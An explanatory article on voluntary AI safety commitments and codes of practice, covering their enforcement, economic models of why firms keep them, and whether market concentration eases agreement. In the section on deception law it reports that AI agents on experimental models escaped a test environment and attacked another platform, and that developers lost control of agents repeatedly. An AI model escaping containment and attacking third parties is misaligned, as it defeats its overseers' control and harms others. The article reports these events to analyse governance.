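# Voluntary commitments and codes of practice for AI developers, and whether market concentration makes them easier to agree

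## What are voluntary commitments and codes of practice for AI developers?

Voluntary commitments are public promises that companies make about their own conduct, often after negotiating with a government. A code of practice is a longer document that sets out detailed measures, and companies can choose whether to sign it. Since 2023, governments in North America, Europe and Asia have used both to obtain safety measures from developers of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The promises include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting the files that hold a trained model, labelling AI-generated images and publishing test results. No regulator can compel a company to keep them, with a partial exception in the European Union.

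Lawyers call voluntary commitments and codes of practice soft law. Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations which government cannot directly enforce. These include private standards, professional guidelines, certification programmes and oversight arrangements inside a company's board. Soft law for AI predates the current wave of the technology. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, describes a database of 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from the last three years of that period. Only about 30% of the 634 publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

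A statute, or "hard law", by contrast, binds everyone within its scope, willing or not, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Companies can choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, and *Voluntary Approaches*, a policy brief on environmental agreements, observes that firms generally stay out when the costs of joining exceed the benefits. A company can also rewrite its own promise, which it cannot do to a statute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several AI governance regimes on six dimensions. The paper gives the voluntary commitments of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) a "failing" mark on four of them, partly because the developers revise the commitments unilaterally. It also credits those developers with investing more in safety infrastructure than any law required.

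### The main types and a timeline

The usual way of classifying voluntary commitments and codes comes from research on pollution agreements. *Environmental Voluntary Approaches* distinguishes unilateral commitments by firms, agreements that industry negotiates with public authorities, and public schemes that an agency designs and firms may join. The AI instruments fit these categories reasonably well. A developer makes a unilateral commitment when it publishes a safety framework, which is its own policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. This is the purest form of self-regulation, because the firm writes the rules and polices itself. The promises that the White House obtained in 2023 and 2026 are negotiated commitments, and Canada's code is a public scheme. The EU code doesn't fit neatly into any category, because it shows developers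 one way to comply with a law that binds them anyway.

| Date | Instrument | Convener | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | US government | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 |
| September 2023 | Canadian Voluntary Code of Conduct | Canadian government | 46 organisations |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, with an OECD reporting framework from February 2025 | G7 governments | No list of signatories; 25 first-round reports |
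| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | UK and South Korean governments | 16 developers |
| December 2024 | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | AI Industry Alliance of China | 17 Chinese companies |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission | Developers that choose it as a route to compliance |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the US accord) | White House | 6 companies |
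| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | French government | 6 countries and 10 companies |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation, a British charity | Participants, but no signatories |

### Who writes the text, who checks it, and what follows a breach

The type of instrument matters less in practice than these three details, as the Canadian code illustrates. It is fairly specific for a voluntary code. Officials took recommendations from 92 respondents between early August and mid-September 2023 (Government of Canada, *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*). The innovation minister launched the finished code on 27 September (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI*, 2023).

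Canada's voluntary code (Government of Canada, 2023) sets out 18 measures under six headings: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. A signatory that develops a publicly available system accepts 16 of them, including a third-party audit before release, a free method for detecting the system's output and a description of the training data. A signatory that only operates such a system accepts six. The code sets no penalties, and because it names no body to check compliance and requires no progress reports, nothing in it would reveal that a signatory had skipped the audit.

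The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has more institutional support. It consists of 11 actions, including testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks, reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations, and securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Much of the wording is loose, even for soft law. Organisations "should" act, "as appropriate", in a manner "commensurate to the risks", so two companies could do very different things and both claim to follow the code. But the G7 governments promised to develop monitoring tools, and they turned to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. In February 2025 the OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire that follows the 11 actions. Companies fill it in and the OECD publishes their answers.

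Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD secretariat checks only that an organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It does not assess the substance of the answers. Its only sanction is to remove an organisation from a public list, for reasons that include late reporting, inaccurate information and conduct that does not match the organisation's own report. The last of these is probably hard to apply, because if the secretariat does not test the answers, someone outside has to notice the discrepancy and complain. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a review of the first 20 reports, found that comparability between companies was "sometimes limited" and noted that participants strongly objected to any ranking.

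The other instruments range from having no check on compliance to having a legal one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) points out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the 2023 commitments. Under the 2026 accord, each company is to hire an external auditor to examine whether its controls exist and work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for hiring the auditor and says there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The administration announced no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Paris Call has no deadlines, according to The Next Web's November 2026 article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris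 Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Dumfries House Principles contain hardly anything to breach, since the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) disclaims any aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Only the EU code is directly backed by a statute, so a developer that abandons the code must still comply with the AI Act.

### Why governments ask and companies agree

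The reason governments give most often for using voluntary codes is speed. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, refers to an "urgent need for guardrails" after the launch of ChatGPT. Canada published a code about two months after opening its consultation. The government had introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, more than a year earlier, in 2022, but it died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election, as MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* recounts.

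Officials had presented the code as a "bridge" to regulations under the act, but the regulations it was meant to lead to do not exist. An entry in a policy database, the OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2025), still includes the wording that firms should apply the measures "in advance of binding regulation", which the government's current text omits. Drafters have described other voluntary instruments as temporary too. The 2023 White House commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The G7 code offers guidance "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. The US accord, quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. For each instrument, it is worth checking whether anyone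 is working on permanent rules.

Voluntary commitments are often used when legislation lacks the votes to pass. Resources (2007), a magazine on environmental economics, advised policymakers that voluntary programmes can play an important role where mandatory ones lack political support or would take a long time. The United States in 2026 fits that description. Duball calls the accord a stopgap, with Congress at an impasse and the president opposed to federal legislation.

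The flexibility of voluntary commitments is useful when officials do not yet know which safety measures work, because they can try some out before writing them into law. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) describes soft law as a "living laboratory" for this reason. A voluntary text can also apply across borders without a treaty. Cooperation from developers is valuable because governments are short of people who understand the systems. Trump said of the leading models that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. Officials who cannot inspect a model have to rely on what its developer discloses, which means that the developer under scrutiny also supplies most of the evidence.

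Companies have their own reasons to accept voluntary commitments, such as avoiding a patchwork of national rules. Inflection AI, which had already signed the White House commitments, praised the G7 code in its 2023 statement *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for extending those promises beyond the United States and harmonising standards. Some organisations that reported to the OECD treated the exercise as a diplomatic signal, others as preparation for regulation or reassurance for clients. Several said it had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let a company try different ways of meeting a goal, whereas a statute would push it to minimise legal risk. Another reason they give is that a public promise can create the impression of significant action while the company changes nothing. The ease of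 making a vague promise that nobody checks probably also played a part.

### Four tests of success

Defenders and critics of these schemes often mean different things by "success". It can mean that firms signed, that they complied, that they did something they would not otherwise have done, or that risk fell. Evidence that a scheme achieved one of these is weak evidence that it achieved the next.

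The number of signatories doesn't show how much of the relevant activity a code covers. Canada's code has 46, but they don't include the developers of ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard or Llama, which the government named as examples of systems within the code's scope. Cohere, a Canadian developer of large models, did sign, as did a bank, a charity for blind people and the body that regulates real-estate brokers in Quebec. Because the code is aimed at advanced general-purpose systems, one signature from a frontier developer would matter more than dozens from organizations like the last three.

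Compliance with a voluntary commitment can be checked only if the commitment is specific and someone can find out whether it was kept. The G7 framework provides a small but unusually clear example, because anyone can see whether an organisation's report has been published. In May 2026 more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete a report in the new format, according to the OECD (2026). By the end of November, about 20 of them appeared among the 35 reports that the OECD had published since October. These included OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, but not Mistral AI or Amazon, whose latest report dated from October 2025. The OECD accepts submissions on a rolling basis, so the missing reports are at worst late, and some may still arrive. Still, completing a questionnaire is among the lightest obligations in this field. Most other promises concern conduct inside the company, where an outsider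 who finds no evidence cannot tell whether the company broke its promise or kept it without disclosing that it had.

It is hard to tell whether a commitment changed a company's behaviour, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without signing. Suppose ten firms promise to have outsiders attack their models before release, and nine do so. Compliance is 90%, but if eight of the nine would have done it anyway, the agreement changed the behaviour of only one firm. Firms also choose whether to sign, and those that already follow a practice find it easiest to promise, so a scheme can show high compliance because it requires little. Economists who study pollution programmes therefore insist on agreeing a realistic baseline beforehand, which the AI schemes have mostly lacked. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment,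 partly to show what they changed because of it.

A company may change its conduct without reducing risk, because the new safeguard may not work or the dangerous activity may move to a developer outside the agreement. Counting signatures can also understate an agreement's effect, since a company that never signs may copy a practice that signatories have made standard. Pollution agreements are easier to evaluate because the pollutant can be measured. Drawing on case studies of such agreements, the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* judged their environmental effectiveness "often questionable". Frontier AI has no equivalent measure, and the harms that worry governments most are rare or have not happened yet. Evaluators therefore use proxies, such as whether a company tested for dangerous capabilities before release and whether its safeguards held when outsiders attacked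 them.

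## Why would a company keep a promise that no regulator can enforce?

A company keeps a voluntary promise when breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it would. That harm can come from legislators who respond with a law, customers or employees who relied on the promise, an insurer or government buyer, or a court that treats the promise as a misleading statement. Economists have studied the threat of legislation most closely, mainly in work on pollution.

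### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, analysed a bargain in which a regulator offers a polluter a voluntary agreement while a binding law remains possible. Suppose the voluntary measure would cost the firm V, the law would cost it L, and the law will pass with probability p if the firm refuses. Refusing then has an expected cost of p times L. A firm that cares only about expected cost prefers the voluntary measure when

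V ≤ pL

If a law would cost a developer $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the developer will accept any voluntary measure that costs up to $30 million. If an election then cuts the chance of a law to 5%, the developer will accept only measures that cost up to $5 million, even though the bill is as strict and the danger as great as before.

The government's position weakens too. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that with a single firm there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, but the amount of pollution control in it depends on the probability of legislation. Suppose a law would cost the firm 100 million dollars and give the public 200 million in benefits. If it has a 30% chance of passing, officials who hold out for it can expect 60 million in benefits, and the firm can expect to spend 30 million. Suppose also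 that a voluntary measure yields 2.50 dollars in benefits for each dollar spent, because the firm can choose the cheapest method. A measure costing 24 million then gives the public the same 60 million, so the two sides can agree on any amount of spending between 24 and 30 million. If the law has only a 5% chance, that range falls to between 4 and 5 million. Officials can truthfully call even such a small measure a better result than they expected from the legislature.

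Contrary to the simple version's assumption, AI developers can't count on signing to remove the threat of a law, because California or the European Union may legislate regardless of what a company promises the White House. If the chance of a law is 30% without an agreement and 20% with one, signing lowers it by only ten points, which is worth about 10 million. The threat also matters only if the company doesn't want the law. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill before Congress, and a company that really wants a law will not make concessions to avoid it.

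The inequality explains why developers sign commitments better than it explains why they keep them. Suppose the costs recur every year, and a developer promised $20 million of annual testing when the chance of a law was 30%. If the chance falls to 5%, the threat justifies only $5 million of that spending. The developer may still carry on if a visible breach would persuade legislators that voluntary action had failed, since that would raise p again. But this depends on somebody noticing the breach and legislators being willing to act on it. If there are several firms, each may also hope that the others' good behaviour will hold off the law.

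### Doing just enough to prevent a stricter law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry that adopts safeguards early, on its own initiative, so that the public has too little reason to campaign for a law. Firms first choose how much pollution to control voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government may add mandatory controls to the voluntary ones.

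People who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby, so they will accept somewhat weaker voluntary safeguards to avoid that work. This gives firms an opportunity to prevent a law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign would win safeguards worth 100 to the public and would cost 30, for a net gain of 70. In the model, firms must offer voluntary safeguards worth more than 70 to prevent the campaign, because it would build on what they had already conceded. If it would bring the total to 110 at a cost of 25, firms must offer 85. The public then gains 85 instead of 70, while the firms avoid both the stricter standard and the cost of lobbying.

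Maxwell and colleagues say that the public would lose if self-regulation weakened the threat of a campaign. That could happen if legislators took an early promise as proof that the problem was solved. If a campaign could now win only 80, still at a cost of 30, the firms would need to offer just 50, and the public would have been better off without the promise.

A more serious difficulty in applying the model to AI is that it treats voluntary controls as binding. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that firms might build the controls into their production technology, which would make them expensive to reverse. But an AI developer can quickly revise a safety policy. It could offer safeguards worth 85, wait for the campaigners to disband and then cut back to 40, and the public would have to pay to organise again. The finding that both sides gain therefore does not hold, at least for promises that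 a company can easily withdraw.

Firms make the most voluntary effort when campaigning for regulation is affordable but still costly. If campaigning is so expensive that nobody will attempt it, firms have no reason to offer anything. If it is very cheap, they may decide that regulation is coming regardless and save their money to fight it. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the role of threats in American data on toxic chemicals, where states with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases. Membership is only an indirect measure of the threat, though.

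Even when the public gains in this model, it gains only relative to the law it could realistically have won, which is usually weaker than the ideal one. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is more pessimistic about government-sponsored schemes. Lyon considers the possibility that they are weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones, whereas earlier papers had treated them as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. An agreement of that kind reflects a low p, and its existence is not evidence that a serious threat produced it.

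### Reputation with customers and staff

A company that refuses to sign can still benefit if its rivals' promises stave off a law, so signatories need some reward that non-signatories don't get. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash argue that this reward is a good reputation. They describe voluntary programmes as clubs whose members pay to meet a standard that gives the public a benefit, such as cleaner air. In return, any number of members can use the club's good name at once, but the club can withhold it from non-members. Membership is informative because the public can't see most of what a firm does about pollution.

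Potoski and Prakash tested the idea on ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a site's environmental effects. Setting up the management system and paying for an outside audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Across about 3,700 American facilities, they found that joining improved compliance with government regulations, after accounting for each facility's past record and the possibility that well-run facilities were more likely to join. They suspected that the standard's reputation made the effort worthwhile, but had no direct evidence of this. Other voluntary programmes had struggled to improve their members' conduct, so joining one is not enough by itself.

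A club has trouble staying both large and demanding. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe the tension between attracting members and upholding standards in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. *Green Clubs*, an economic model of such programmes, adds the problem of congestion, in which each new member helps the environment but makes membership less distinctive.

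Most AI commitments so far make poor clubs by these standards. Joining requires little of a company, and few commitments provide for an audit or for expelling a member. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers learns almost nothing about their testing from knowing that one signed the G7 code or Canada's. An outside audit, which the US accord requires, could make membership more informative if auditors publish enough detail. Officials and business customers would probably be the most receptive audience. When Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three certified plants, only one thought that certification sent a signal to consumers, but all nine environmental regulators they spoke to recognised the standard.

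AI companies advertise safety to ordinary users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI reproduces the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and marketing that assures parents ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers. OpenAI evidently believes that safety sells. But users mostly notice how a chatbot treats them and their children. They can't see whether the developer properly isolated an experimental model during testing, so they are unlikely to reward the company for doing so or punish it for failing to.

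Employees can see whether a developer keeps its promises, and it needs them more than it needs any single customer, but their disapproval may not be enough to hold it to those promises. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private suit over the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a user's mental health, quotes a warning from the company's leading safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to beat competitors. If that is right, OpenAI released the model despite its own experts' objections. Employees did provide evidence for the suit, which relies partly on an employee's later account of the launch.

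### Promises that record existing practice

Some safeguards pay for themselves. Testing a model for security flaws, for instance, may spare a developer an expensive recall. The threat model can allow for this. Let B be what the firm gains privately from a safeguard. The firm adopts it without any agreement if V is no more than B. An agreement backed by a threat changes the firm's conduct only when

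B < V ≤ B + pL

Suppose B is 25 million dollars and the law would again cost 100 million. The firm will adopt a safeguard costing 20 million even if there is no chance of a law. With a 30% chance of a law, it will accept a safeguard costing up to 55 million. With a 5% chance, its limit is 30 million, of which it would have spent 25 million for its own reasons. As the threat weakens, agreements will more closely match what companies already do, and companies will find them easier to sign and comply with.

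A promise like this can still be useful. If competition later makes the safeguard unprofitable, the developer will find it harder to drop quietly after publicly promising to keep it, particularly if the promise was precise enough for outsiders to notice the change.

### Insurance, liability and government contracts

An insurer can make a safeguard a condition of cover, and a government agency can write one into a contract. The promise then becomes a contractual duty, and the other party can refuse to pay if the developer breaks it. This works only if the developer needs the cover or the contract. The largest companies may be able to bear their own losses or sell to someone else. A government customer can also ask a supplier to remove a safeguard that gets in its way.

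Companies also have reason to be careful because injured people can sue them, and a safety promise can help a plaintiff show what the company knew and which precautions it considered reasonable. The lawyers in the Lines case, for example, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of safety that "we are committed to doing it", and allege that the company did not follow through. It isn't clear how well older legal doctrines fit AI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* points out that product liability law developed around physical goods, while a chatbot's output varies with every conversation.

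### When a broken promise counts as deception

Consumer law offers the most direct way to penalise a broken promise. The US federal government and the states ban deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long used the federal ban against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The government has to show that the company misled people, not that the promise was a contract. A statement about the present ("we monitor every test") is easier to challenge than one about the future ("we intend to monitor"), because a court can compare it with what the company was doing at the time.

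Several state attorneys general have applied this reasoning to AI safety. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, among other grounds. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). By mid-October, eight states had filed consumer-protection suits against the company (Phillips, 2026). These cases mostly concern what ChatGPT does to its users rather than the catastrophic risks that voluntary commitments address.

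California's case is closer to them. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In August, 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter saying it may have broken consumer-protection law (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They demanded that it preserve its records and stop this type of testing until it could show that the tests were under control. California opened an investigation, served a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November.

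The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* combines a public-nuisance claim with one under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed signs that its agents had got out and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. It also alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That may be a fair point about the incidents, but it does not show that OpenAI's assurances were accurate.

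Attorneys general have treated an AI company's safety statements as enforceable, but no court is known to have ruled on their claims as of early December 2026. A win for the states would also give companies a reason to make vaguer promises, or none, because deception law punishes misleading statements.

California has partly closed that escape route with the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which since the start of 2026 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still decides what its framework contains (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits it to assigning each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says that OpenAI has since released major models, including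 GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did assess those models under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replies that that policy does not cover loss of control.

In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported. A developer that writes its own rules can make them vague enough to allow this defence, and SB 53 does little to prevent that.

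The fines are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion. Even if the state caught every breach and always imposed the maximum, the fine alone would not justify a safeguard that cost more than $1 million per violation avoided. California wants an injunction ordering OpenAI to stop its risky testing, and if that delayed the company's next model, it would probably cost OpenAI more than any fine available under SB 53.

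## Why might a market with few firms make agreement easier?

A promise that restrains only some of the firms in an industry may achieve little, and each firm would prefer that its rivals restrain themselves. Some policy researchers think this problem is easier to solve in a concentrated market, where a few firms produce most of the output. Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, make this argument about AI in CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026). They suggest that policymakers may find it easier to use voluntary commitments and codes of practice when there are only a handful of key players, because coordinating a small group is more feasible than negotiating with one giant or dealing with many small companies. They give the idea one sentence, and CNAS disclaims any causal argument that one market structure is better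 than another.

That sentence combines several claims, and some are much stronger than others.

The strongest reason is coverage, the share of the relevant activity that signatories carry out. If three companies train nearly all frontier models, a code signed by all three covers nearly all frontier training. Coverage is the same whether the code is strict or requires nothing.

Bargaining should also be simpler with fewer parties. If every firm must agree with every other, six firms form 15 pairs and 50 firms form 1,225. A government that negotiates with each firm separately would need only six negotiations, or 50. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, call it intuitive that larger groups find coordination harder, but add that economists have written little on the question.

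Checking compliance takes less work when there are fewer firms. A team of 40 reviewers could assign eight people to each of five developers, but with 500 developers each reviewer would have to cover about a dozen. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes this point about a proposed rule that developers submit a structured argument for the safety of each system. With few developers in scope, enforcement costs the regulator less, and its reviews are likely to be quicker and more thorough. Voluntary agreements need enforcement too, as *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007) points out, and someone has to pay for it. But having fewer developers doesn't make their conduct visible, because each one can still hide its test results.

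The other two claims are that firms in a small group deal with each other repeatedly, so each can respond to what the others did last time, and that each firm receives a larger share of whatever the group achieves. The claim about shares comes from the economist Mancur Olson.

### Olson on small groups

Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will often fail to act on it, because each can enjoy the result without contributing. Small groups are a partial exception, because one member may gain enough from the result to provide it alone.

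Suppose a shared facility for testing models would cost $10 million and save the industry $60 million. With five equal firms, each saves $12 million, so any of them would build the facility alone if nobody else did. With 50 equal firms, each saves only $1.2 million, so none would build it alone. Even with five firms, each may delay because it would prefer another firm to pay.

The example assumes that the benefit is a fixed sum, so each firm's share shrinks as the number of firms grows. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell objected that many benefits don't work this way. If a good costs about the same no matter how many people share it, they argued, a larger group should be more likely to provide it, because it has more resources and is more likely to include a few members who care a great deal. Larger groups act less often only where the cost rises with the number of people who share the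 good.

Developers can share the results of safety research. A method for detecting a dangerous ability costs no more to invent if 50 developers use it instead of five, and a large industry might even produce more such methods. Delaying a release is different, because every developer that joins loses something by waiting. Olson's argument therefore supports concentration mainly when firms must agree to hold back, which is also the hardest kind of agreement to reach.

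### The threat of a law when there are many firms

Segerson and Miceli's inequality, V ≤ pL, describes a single firm deciding whether to sign. With several firms, one of them can break its promise while the others keep theirs. Let V now be what it saves by doing so, L again the cost of a law, and d the amount by which its breach raises the chance of a law. It keeps the promise if

V ≤ dL

If V is $10 million and L is $100 million, d must be at least 0.1, meaning the firm must believe that its own breach would make a law at least ten percentage points more likely. Suppose that the complete collapse of an agreement would raise the chance of a law by 50 points, and that every firm contributes equally to this. With five firms, each accounts for ten points, which is just enough to make it comply. With 500 firms, each accounts for a tenth of a point, so a breach would save a firm $10 million and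 add only $100,000 to its expected loss from a law. The result is the same if the 500 firms are smaller, because dividing both V and L by 100 leaves the required d at 0.1.

AI developers could save computing power by leaving out safety guardrails. CNAS cites reports that guardrails take up between 5% and 16% of the computing power used to run leading models, and suggests that companies will be less willing to accept such overhead in a wide-open market where competitors don't.

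The even split is the weak point of this example. A leading developer's breach would probably alarm legislators more than a start-up's, so one giant among 500 firms might still have a d of 0.1. A disaster at an obscure company could also lead to a law as surely as one at OpenAI. In that case, d depends on how severe and how public the breach is, and concentration matters less. If nobody finds out about a breach, d is zero for a firm of any size.

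### How many firms have to join?

An agreement may survive some free riding, in which firms benefit from other firms' restraint without restraining themselves. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) models how much free riding an agreement can survive. In the model, a regulator sets a pollution target for a whole industry and threatens to tax every firm if the industry misses it.

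Their simplest example has two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns $100, and cutting emissions by x units costs x² dollars. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and threatens a tax of $4 per unit emitted. Under the tax, each firm would cut two units, spend $4 on the cut and $32 on the tax, and keep $64. If both volunteer, each cuts two units, pays no tax and keeps $96. If only one volunteers, it has to cut all four units and keeps $84, while the other keeps $100.

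If a firm expects its rival to volunteer, it gets $100 by staying out and $96 by joining, so it stays out. If it expects its rival to stay out, it gets $84 by volunteering and $64 by staying out, so it volunteers. One firm therefore joins, the other free rides, and the industry meets its target. This costs more than necessary, because one firm makes a deep cut when shallower cuts by both would have been cheaper.

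With more firms, only the smallest number that makes the agreement worthwhile for its members will join. If any one of them leaves, the rest give up and the tax takes effect. Dawson and Segerson proved that such a group exists whatever the size of the industry. Taken literally, that result undercuts the argument that concentration makes agreement easier, because an industry of 500 firms can reach the target as well as an industry of five.

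The example is less reassuring than it looks, as extending it to larger industries shows. With five firms and the same 20% cut, two participants are enough. Each keeps $75 and would drop to $64 by leaving, and each can plausibly believe that the other would abandon the deal if it left. With 500 firms, the minimum is 167 participants, each of which keeps about $64.14. Leaving would cost a participant 14 cents, and it would have to believe that 166 other companies would abandon the deal over one departure.

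In the five-firm case, having no agreement is also stable. A firm that signed alone would have to make the entire cut and would end up with nothing, so no firm wants to go first. A government can help by getting two firms to sign at the same time, which is easier to arrange than 167 simultaneous signatures.

The model fits AI badly in one respect. Polluters can make up for a free rider by cutting more themselves, because only the total matters. Developers can't do that for many of the risks that worry governments. If two companies test their models twice as thoroughly, a third company's untested model is no safer. The minimum participation for such risks may therefore be close to every frontier developer, and an AI agreement might fail because of a free rider that a pollution agreement could tolerate. Free riders may also gain more than the avoidance of a law. Brau and Carraro (2011) note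 in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* that an agreement can spread low-cost methods of reducing harm to firms that never signed. This spillover is welcome because it helps those firms reduce harm too.

### What the economics of price fixing implies

Economists have worked out precisely how the number of firms affects an agreement that no court will enforce, but their result concerns agreements to keep prices high. Suppose n identical firms tacitly agree to charge a monopoly price and share the profit equally. Any firm can cut its price slightly and take the whole market for one period. If one does, the others start a price war that permanently wipes out profits.

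What a firm does depends on its discount factor, δ, the value today of one dollar received next period. If the total profit is 1 per period, staying loyal is worth 1/n now and in every later period, or 1/(n(1 − δ)) in all. Cheating is worth 1 now and nothing afterwards. Loyalty pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Ivaldi and colleagues derive this condition and show how other features of a market, such as innovation, change it. Existing firms have less future profit to protect if a newcomer's invention could drive them out, so the required discount factor rises. The last column of the table assumes a 20% chance of this in each period.

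| Number of firms | Minimum discount factor | Highest interest rate at which the agreement holds | Minimum discount factor with a 20% chance per period of being displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% | 1.04 (impossible) |
| 50 | 0.98 | 2% | 1.23 (impossible) |

A firm that prefers money now to money later can't have a discount factor above 1. With that much disruption, six firms therefore could not sustain the agreement however patient they were, though three still could. This supports the case that concentration helps, but it also suggests that agreements may be harder to sustain in industries that change as fast as AI does.

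A "period" is the time a firm can cheat before its rivals respond. If six firms need two years to discover a breach instead of one, the minimum annual discount factor that sustains the agreement rises from 0.83 to 0.91. Prices are usually easy to observe, but outsiders may not learn that a developer cut short its safety tests until years later, if ever.

Punishing a company that breaks the agreement is a bigger problem. In a cartel, the other firms can start a price war, which hurts the cheat and benefits customers. The equivalent for a safety agreement would be for every other developer to cut its own testing, which would endanger the public and possibly the developers themselves. Companies could instead expose the cheat or support a law, but neither works as automatically as a price cut.

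The incentives also differ, because members of a price-fixing group profit in every period, whereas a safety agreement costs its members money and benefits them only if it prevents a law or an accident. The firms in the formula are also identical, but Ivaldi and colleagues found that differences in cost or quality make collusion harder, because a stronger firm gains more from cheating and has less to fear from retaliation. A developer with a clear technical lead is in a similar position.

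Even for prices, the formula describes when an agreement could last, not whether firms will reach one. Studies of real cartels have found mixed evidence on whether cartels are more common in industries with fewer firms. Anything that helps rivals coordinate on safety may also help them coordinate on prices, so competition authorities have reason to be suspicious. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) left open whether the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that grew out of the 2023 White House commitments, would lean towards cooperation or collusion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that working together could attract antitrust scrutiny.

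### Racing to be first

Developers of frontier AI may also be competing for a prize much larger than the cost of any law. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI.

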